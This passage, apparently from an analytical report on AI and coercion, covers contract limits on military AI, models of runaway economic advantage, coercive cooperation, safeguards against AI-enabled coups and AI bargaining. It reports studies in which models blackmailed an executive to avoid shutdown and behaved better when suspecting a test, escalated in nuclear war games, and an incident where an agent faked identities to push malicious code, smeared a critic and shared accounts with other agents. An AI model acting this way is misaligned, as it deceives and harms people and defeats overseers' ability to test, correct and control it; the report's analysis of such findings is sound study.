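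Abuse can be difficult to stop even when nobody controls the whole system. Flock Safety's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and businesses and neighbourhood associations own much of the data they collect. Informal sharing of this data with police lets federal agencies get around some state laws. When something goes wrong, the company, its customers and the police can each blame somebody else.

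Sania and her co-authors looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left those that restrain them for later research, so their findings don't mean that a Dutch welfare office is as dangerous as the police in Xinjiang. One of their cases shows why restraints matter. Amsterdam scrapped SlimmeCheck after a series of bias audits, and it is the only one of the six systems that officials have formally dismantled.

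### The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department

Governments buy many AI systems from private companies, so a company's terms of sale can also restrain what a government does. A disagreement over such terms between the US defence department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became public in February 2026.

The department wanted to be able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic accepted most military uses but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI could assemble scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. Department officials replied that they did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier should not dictate how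 the armed forces operate.

Anthropic refused to give way. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and said military contractors could not do business with it. Anthropic disputed how far such a ban could legally reach and challenged it in court. OpenAI, a competitor, made an agreement with the Defense Department. It accepted lawful use of its models but said the agreement ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

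The two sides' terms could permit the same actions today but differ greatly in future. Limits set by law change when the law changes or when government lawyers interpret it differently, whereas limits written into a contract stay the same until both parties agree to change them. The department still had a reasonable point about authority. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and a company that can veto military decisions might use that power badly.

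If the department had bought from someone else, Anthropic would have lost only the department's business. Telling other firms not to deal with Anthropic goes further, because it makes refusal costly. Basu's landlord similarly threatened to stop trading with any merchant who dealt with a labourer who had refused to work for him. Such pressure might be justified if a supplier really endangered the armed forces, but it is hard to call the resulting terms voluntary.

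### When an economic lead keeps growing

AI could also change what one state can demand of another. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) examines when an early lead in AI would fade and when it would keep growing. His model compares two economies by the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI is easier to use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the income from both pays for more hardware.

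The simplest version leaves out limits on hardware. Let x be the leader's advantage in technology and z its advantage in deployment. Once any initial head start has ended, they change each year as follows:

change in x = ax + βz

change in z = bz + ρx

If a and b are negative, each advantage shrinks by itself as the follower catches up. The numbers β and ρ measure how strongly each advantage adds to the other. Both advantages disappear over time if ab is greater than βρ. For example, if each shrinks by itself at 20% a year, ab is 0.04. The follower catches up if β and ρ are both 0.1, since βρ is then 0.01, but the gap keeps growing if both are 0.9, since βρ is then 0.81. If a is positive, because better AI speeds up AI research, the gap always grows.

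Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a gap between leader and follower that widens on its own. He ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap grew slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

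These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for *a*, so they are not probabilities. He drew *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which made it positive in about five-eighths of all his simulations, but it was positive in 96% of those with a hundredfold gap. Anyone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development that much should expect far fewer extreme results.

He also tested measures introduced once the leader's income was already five times the follower's. The table shows how often medium-strength measures prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have occurred.

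| Measure against the leader | AI speeds up its own development | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting its AI development, chips and hardware | 6% | 68% |
| Restricting its markets and the spread of its AI | 1% | 15% |

Acting earlier generally worked better, which gives a state that fears falling behind a reason to act before it knows whether the danger is real. Its rival may see these measures as an attack.

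Sytsma states that his report makes no claim about coercive dominance and does not assess welfare. A wider income gap does not by itself make the poorer country worse off. Suppose two countries both start with an income of 1, and 20 years later one has 200 and the other has 2. The second country is twice as rich as before, unless the first uses its wealth to take something from it. The report's model also leaves out alliances and assumes that AI can perfectly replace human workers.

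Whether the leader could turn its wealth into coercive power depends on how the weaker state can still respond. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" held by experts who think the first actor with vastly superhuman AI could easily disable any opponent's defences, perhaps including its nuclear weapons, and then stop all other AI programmes by threat or force. Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without making possible weapons that could disable an opponent's defences in this way. The paper classifies these views but doesn't test which is right.

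Some supporters of the dominance doctrine hope to avoid a war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested that once the United States is clearly winning, it should offer its adversaries a deal. They would accept limits on AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. China might well gain from such a deal, but it would also be bargaining under a threat if it expected the United States to respond to a refusal by shutting down China's AI programme by force.

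### Can coercion produce cooperation?

The engineer Eric Drexler defends a kind of pressure meant to benefit both sides. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he imagines two great powers that can each use AI to seek either domination or a secure defence. He gives the outcomes the following illustrative values.

| | B seeks defence | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| A seeks defence | A 95, B 95 | A −100, B 100 |
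| A seeks domination | A 100, B −100 | Each might get 100 or −100 |

Drexler expects AI to make everyone very rich, so domination is worth only slightly more than mutual security. With these values, a state choosing between mutual security and a race should race only if its chance of winning is above 97.5%.

Drexler thinks states race because they don't realise that AI could make a secure defence possible, because their institutions are used to rivalry, and because they don't trust each other. If one state sees that possibility before a rival does, he argues, it should press the rival towards the safer outcome. He calls this "coercive cooperation" and distinguishes it from ordinary coercion because the first state only wants its rival to overcome internal obstacles to something already in the rival's interest, not to make a concession.

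But B may be right to be reluctant. If B limits itself to defence, A gets 100 by seeking domination and only 95 by cooperating. If A seeks domination, B is sure to lose 100 by limiting itself to defence, while a race gives it a chance. Unless one side is almost certain to win the race, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so B could understand everything Drexler says and still refuse. Drexler recognises the problem and expects AI to help each side verify what the other is doing. Until such verification works, pressure might push B into a risk it is right to avoid.

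Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from Schelling. A threatens B if it promises to punish B at some loss to itself. A warns B if it only describes what will happen anyway, such as the growing danger of an arms race. An honest warning informs B without changing its options. But A's own weapons are part of the danger. Telling B about them is a warning if A would build them whatever B did, but if A builds more because B refused its proposal, A has made refusal worse for B. Drexler calls this a natural response to a state that may be hostile, but B could reasonably see it as a punishment. He also accepts that governments could still make ordinary threats.

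Different agreements can benefit both sides but divide the gains differently. Suppose two sides, A and B, each expect a payoff of 0 from a race. A treaty that gives each of them 95 is better for both, but so is one that gives A 99 and B 10. If A can exert enough pressure, it may get the second treaty and truthfully say that B has gained. A may also sincerely believe that the second treaty is the only realistic one.

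Pressure towards a mutually beneficial outcome therefore avoids only some of the objections to coercion. Unlike the robbery, it may make both sides better off. But if A threatens B into signing, the agreement is still coerced, and A needs a better justification than its own opinion of what is good for B. A parent can justify pulling a child out of the road because the child cannot judge the danger. A government can much less easily say this about a rival with its own scientists and intelligence services. A's case would be stronger if B could check the evidence and the treaty put equal limits on A.

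### Wider access, better defence and the steps to catastrophe

Davidson and colleagues accept that exclusive access would be much less dangerous if many people had the same capabilities, because they could keep one another in check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main risks of rapid AI progress. It proposes keeping the best AI available to many parties, and recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries so that no single government could easily cut off the others.

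But equal access to a model doesn't create equal power. A government with enough computers to run a million copies has much more help than a newspaper that can afford ten, and only the government has an army. Some capabilities are also too dangerous to give to everyone. A model that can design weapons might protect people from a dictator but also help a terrorist. Davidson and his co-authors therefore suggest sharing general help with analysis and strategy as widely as is safe, and having several independent bodies supervise work on weapons and hacking.

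AI could also strengthen defence and oversight. An AI that can find a weakness in a military computer can also help the computer's owner repair it, and an auditor with good AI could read far more records than a human team. This helps most if defenders get the new tools first. Davidson and his co-authors recommend using strong AI hacking abilities to secure governments, AI companies and essential infrastructure before anyone deploys those abilities widely. However, better technology may not make auditors more independent if a president controls both the best AI and the auditors' budget.

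Even a large concentration of power need not end in catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step from an initial failure to a permanent disaster needs its own evidence. For example, handing decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people who can still take those decisions back. In a coup, someone must have the necessary AI and want to use it, the systems must work, other forces must fail to stop the coup, and its leader must then stay in power. If these five steps were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all five would be about 3%. At 80% each, it would be about 33%.

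The steps are probably not independent, since AI good enough to win a coup would also help its owner keep power. A coup can also do enormous harm without being permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki's argument is a good reason to doubt confident predictions of disaster, but a much weaker reason to leave the early steps unguarded.

### Which restraints the safeguards would restore

Most of the proposed safeguards try to restore something that human enforcers or competing groups now provide.

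| Safeguard | Restraint it would restore | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI systems to refuse illegal orders | Enforcers can refuse | The leader misleads them, or the law is disputed |
| Divide command of military AI among several people | The leader needs other people's agreement | He appoints all of them |
| Let independent auditors examine models and training data | Others can find out whom a system serves | Auditors lack access or skill |
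| Buy military AI from several developers | Other forces can resist | All the developers rely on the same underlying AI |
| Share strong capabilities | Opponents can compete | Computing power remains concentrated |
| Put limits on use into contracts | A supplier can refuse | The government punishes the supplier or finds another |

Buying military machines from several developers can lower or raise the risk of a coup, depending on how many developers' machines a coup would need. Suppose there is a 10% chance that any one developer's machines would obey a coup leader, independently of the others. If an army has two suppliers and a coup needs both sets of machines, the chance that both would obey is 1%. But if either set could carry out the coup while the other stands by, the chance that at least one would obey is 19%, almost twice the risk with a single supplier. Very small forces have carried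 out coups, so a second supplier is useful only if its machines can and will stop the first supplier's machines.

Evidence from Gaza and the United States suggests that rules that rely on careful users are weak, because analysts and police could meet the formal requirements without much thought. Sania and colleagues recommend building limits into the systems themselves and assuming that somebody will later try to use the systems for another purpose. For example, a fare system that never stored passengers' faces would have been less useful to Moscow's police.

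A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues think they would still help, because some leaders might consider a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. Removing a safeguard also takes time and may alert others. That protection is weakest during wars and other emergencies, when a leader can most easily argue that checks cause dangerous delays.

Safeguards should be easier to agree on before anyone knows who will control the most capable AI. A party that expects to lose the next election has good reason to limit what the next president can do with an army of machines, and a company that may fall behind has good reason to limit what the leading company can do with its AI. Once a party or company has a secure lead, it has much less to gain from accepting limits.

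## AI systems that bargain and make threats

AI systems can take over decisions about what to demand and whom to threaten, which a president with an army of machines still makes personally. People may also let these systems negotiate a company's contracts or dispute a household's bills. The systems will have to reach agreements with people and with each other. Dafoe and colleagues want to make them good at reaching agreements, but worry that the same skills would make them good at making threats.

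When a machine bargains, whose gains should count is not obvious. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "welfare" to mean how far agents achieve their objectives, which need not involve anyone's well-being. By that definition, a program that extorts money gains welfare even if no person's life improves. It is simpler to count only people, including those a program acts for. If a hacker threatens to disable a household's AI assistant and the assistant pays him, the household bears the loss.

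### Four skills and their coercive uses

Dafoe and colleagues divide cooperative skill into understanding, communication, commitment and the design of institutions. They illustrate the cooperative uses of these skills with self-driving cars, but self-driving cars could also use them to coerce.

Understanding means knowing what others want, believe and can do. A self-driving car with this ability can make room for a driver who urgently needs to cross several lanes. It can also force its way in front of a driver who will always brake to avoid a crash.

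A self-driving car that can communicate with other cars can warn those behind it about debris on the road, but the warning helps only if they believe it. Once a car has learned how to get others to believe it, it can also convince them that it will ram any car that doesn't let it pass.

A driver may be willing to let a car into her lane only if it commits to moving on instead of staying there. But a car that visibly commits to never slowing down forces everyone else to give way or crash.

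Institutions can help drivers, for instance through an app that coordinates their routes so that everyone arrives sooner. But the company that runs the app could also threaten to send a delivery firm's vans into traffic jams unless the firm pays extra.

Commitment is the most worrying of the four because machines may be much better at it than people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of a program that commits to erasing private information after using it, which no human can reliably do. The same ability would help extortionists as well as honest traders, because both would want a program that automatically hands over what was promised once they are paid. Suppose a hacker encrypts files worth 100 to their owner and demands 40 for the key. She will pay only if she thinks there is more than a 40% chance of getting the files back. If she puts the chance at 30%, he gets nothing.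 If a program released the key automatically on payment, she would have no doubt, and he could demand almost 100.

Machines can also make a threat more believable by removing the person who might relent. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an attack incapacitated the country's leaders. Such a threat is believable only to the extent that nobody can call it off, which gives whoever makes it a reason to give up control. That is dangerous if the machine makes a mistake. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted the system.

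If several parties can commit themselves this way, each may rush to do so first. But they can also use this ability defensively. For example, a company could commit its software never to pay a ransom.

### Talk that a listener can ignore

Dafoe and colleagues ask whether some skills help cooperation more than coercion, so that researchers could concentrate on those. Their first candidate is cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and not binding. They think it plausibly favours cooperation because a listener can ignore a channel that does her more harm than good.

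The right to ignore messages works fairly well for offers. Suppose an assistant receives proposals from strangers, and its owner gains 2 from each honest one it accepts and loses 10 from each dishonest one. Listening benefits the owner on average as long as fewer than one proposal in six is dishonest. If the share rises above that, the assistant can stop listening and prevent further losses. However, it has to know roughly what share of proposals are dishonest, and a skilled deceiver will try to hide that. Ignoring further messages also doesn't recover what the owner has already lost.

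Ignoring messages works less well against threats, because a gunman who has already committed to carrying out his threat may still hurt a victim who covers her ears. Cheap talk therefore favours cooperation mainly where ignoring a message is safe.

### Proof, records and readable code

Other advances may help people tell the truth without helping them lie. Dafoe and colleagues mention trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify what someone has observed. Such proof could allow mutually beneficial sales that exaggeration would otherwise prevent.

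But proof can also make coercion more profitable. The coercer who made only 5.5 per target on average could not tell the half who would give up 12 from the half who would give up 4. If he could use bank records to tell them apart, he could demand 12 from the first group and 4 from the second, making 8 on average without having to punish anyone. This avoids the waste of punishment, but he keeps the whole gain, since paying 4 is as bad for the second group as the punishment was. A target could refuse to show her records, but if everyone in the second group shows theirs, he will assume that she belongs to the first.

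Verification would also expose bluffers, such as the robber with the toy gun. It therefore favours cooperation when people can demand proof from others and safely refuse to give their own. A victim of coercion usually cannot do this.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests giving each AI agent a unique identifier so that others can keep a record of its behavior. An agent could use this record to build a reputation for being dangerous as well as for being honest. The paper expects reputations for being dangerous to be less common, because an agent that wants to be feared has to spend resources carrying out its threats and then escape punishment. That is reasonable where threats take a lot of resources to carry out, but less reassuring where they take few, as wrecking a shop did for Ann.

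Programs might even read each other's code before dealing with each other, although this has no practical applications yet. Reading the code would let others trade safely with a program that hands over the goods once the money arrives, but it would also make a program that gives in to threats an easy victim.

### A cartel that all its members sign

The last candidate is a commitment that several parties make together, such as a legal contract. Ann can threaten Ben's shop without his permission, but if a device could bind her only with his agreement, she couldn't use it to back up that threat, because he would never agree. They could still use it to guarantee that they would share the van.

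The bakers' cartel shows that this rule leaves out losses to people outside the agreement. Each of the two bakers makes 12 at the agreed price of 6, but either could make 23.40 by cutting his price to 5.90 and selling all six loaves himself. Each therefore has a strong reason to cheat, so a promise alone may not last. If software could hold them both to the agreed price, both would sign, and their customers would be worse off.

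The cartel doesn't coerce its customers, because nobody threatens to harm them if they refuse to buy. Requiring every party's consent to a contract protects the parties from threats, but outsiders can still lose, and can even be threatened. The same two bakers could sign a contract to smash the windows of any third baker who opened a shop in the town. They wouldn't need the third baker's consent, because only the two of them would be parties to the contract.

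A stricter rule would require consent from everyone a commitment might harm. That would stop both contracts, but it would also let any customer block a price rise the bakers needed to cover the cost of flour. A more workable rule would require consent from anyone a commitment threatens with punishment, and leave cartels to competition law.

Competition law may become harder to apply. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce price-fixing contracts, so members of a cartel have to trust each other or punish cheats themselves. Software that could bind members to an agreement without a court would remove that difficulty. Pricing programs may even be able to collude without a contract. From 2017 onwards, many German petrol stations adopted programs that adjust prices automatically. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats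 as strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude.

### Blackmail in an invented company

Having a skill doesn't mean a system will use it to coerce anyone. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 language models from several developers. In the best-known one, a model had access to an invented company's email, from which it could learn that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers had also given the model a goal that conflicted with the company's new plans.

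Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. This was attempted coercion under the pressure approach, but under the enforcement approach it is as doubtful a case of coercion as other blackmail.

The researchers had designed the scenario so that blackmail was one of very few ways for the model to save itself or its goal. They mentioned the affair and the shutdown close together in a small set of emails, which may have suggested to the model that it was supposed to connect them. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed the executive more often when it stated that the situation was real (55% of runs) than when it stated that it was being tested (6.5%).

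That difference also makes good results hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, hardly ever did such things in its tests, but the model also remarked much more often that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model behaved worse in some tests. Training had probably improved its conduct, but some of the improvement may have depended on its recognising tests.

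The 96% rate also measures only how often a model made threats in the experiment, and hardly any task in actual use resembles it. Anthropic knew of no such blackmail outside tests when it published the results. If one task in ten million put a model in a similar position, a model that did a billion tasks a month would be in that position 100 times. It would make about 96 threats if it behaved as it did in the experiment. Developers would need records of actual use to estimate how often the position arises.

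### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave language models a wider choice of threats and concessions. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both players announced an intended action and then secretly chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. With a small probability, an accident replaced a player's action with a more extreme one.

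The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation, as a share of the times it played.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear war or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice further.

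After the 268 nuclear threats or strikes whose aftermath Payne could observe, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return to its starting position.

One possible reason is that the models gave each other poor assurances. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but it went further than announced in 60% to 70% of its more aggressive moves. An opponent therefore had little reason to expect that giving in would limit the damage.

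The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. Whichever side escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that backed down alone automatically lost territory. Every gain for one side was a loss for the other, so no agreement could improve both scores. Payne's experiment shows how models use threats when cooperation can't benefit both sides, but not whether they would prefer threats to a bargain that could.

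GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most depending on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of its appearances. With one, it used them every time and won six games out of eight. Payne suggests that its training had made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. He acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not be the only cause, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

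A much larger study found less support for nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend what a real state should do in situations written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. Half of the situations were about escalation. In those, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Threats were much more common than strikes, which no model recommended in more than 1.9% of answers.

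The two sets of figures are less contradictory than they look. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whether a model used a weapon at any point in a game. A model with a 5% chance of using one on each turn, regardless of its earlier moves, would use one at least once in about 54% of 15-turn games. The models also had different tasks, advising a government in Jensen's study and trying to win in Payne's.

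Jensen and colleagues give another reason not to speak of a model's fixed tendencies. They asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions about escalation. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models made more forceful recommendations when the researchers added that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible.

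Models can look much more peaceful in a game that rewards cooperation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which successful strategies passed from one generation of agents to the next. Agents based on an earlier version of Claude kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. That version may have had a milder disposition than the one in Payne's games, but the payoffs also differed, and nobody has tested both versions in both games.

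### An agent that pressured a software maintainer

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a case involving real people. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond their task. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

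In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. According to the trade publication SC Media, an outsider warned the maintainer that the code was malicious, and the agent used a separate false account to try to discredit him. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

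AISI describes pressure on the maintainer but no threat. The agent didn't tell him anything bad would happen if he refused, and it had no evident way to hurt him. Several apparent strangers asking for the same thing can make refusal uncomfortable, but refusing left him about as well off as if they had never written. The messages were therefore not coercive by Dafoe and colleagues' definition, which requires threats or force. The attack on the outsider's reputation was hostile but not coercive either, since the agent wasn't demanding anything from him in return for stopping.

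Deception describes the agent's conduct better. Like the swindler who pretends to collect for a hospital, it tried to get the maintainer to agree based on false beliefs about who was asking and what the code would do. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) likewise treats coercion and deception as separate ways in which AI systems can wrong people. The malicious code itself is closer to force. If it had reached other people's computers, it would have run there without their consent, as a thief takes a wallet from someone who is asleep.

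The agents in the incident also cooperated. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. The agents helped each other at the risk of harming everyone else, like the thieves who benefit from a reputation system.

This is better evidence than the blackmail experiment of how AI systems behave outside invented settings, because the agent dealt with real people and nobody had asked it to deceive them. But it still comes from a test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although agents sometimes broke the rules even when they did not believe this. Nobody had told them not to deceive people online. AISI does not know how far the agent understood that its targets were real, or how likely such behaviour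 is elsewhere.

The maintainer could protect himself by checking the code and saying no, but that would not have been enough if the agent had found something to blackmail him with.
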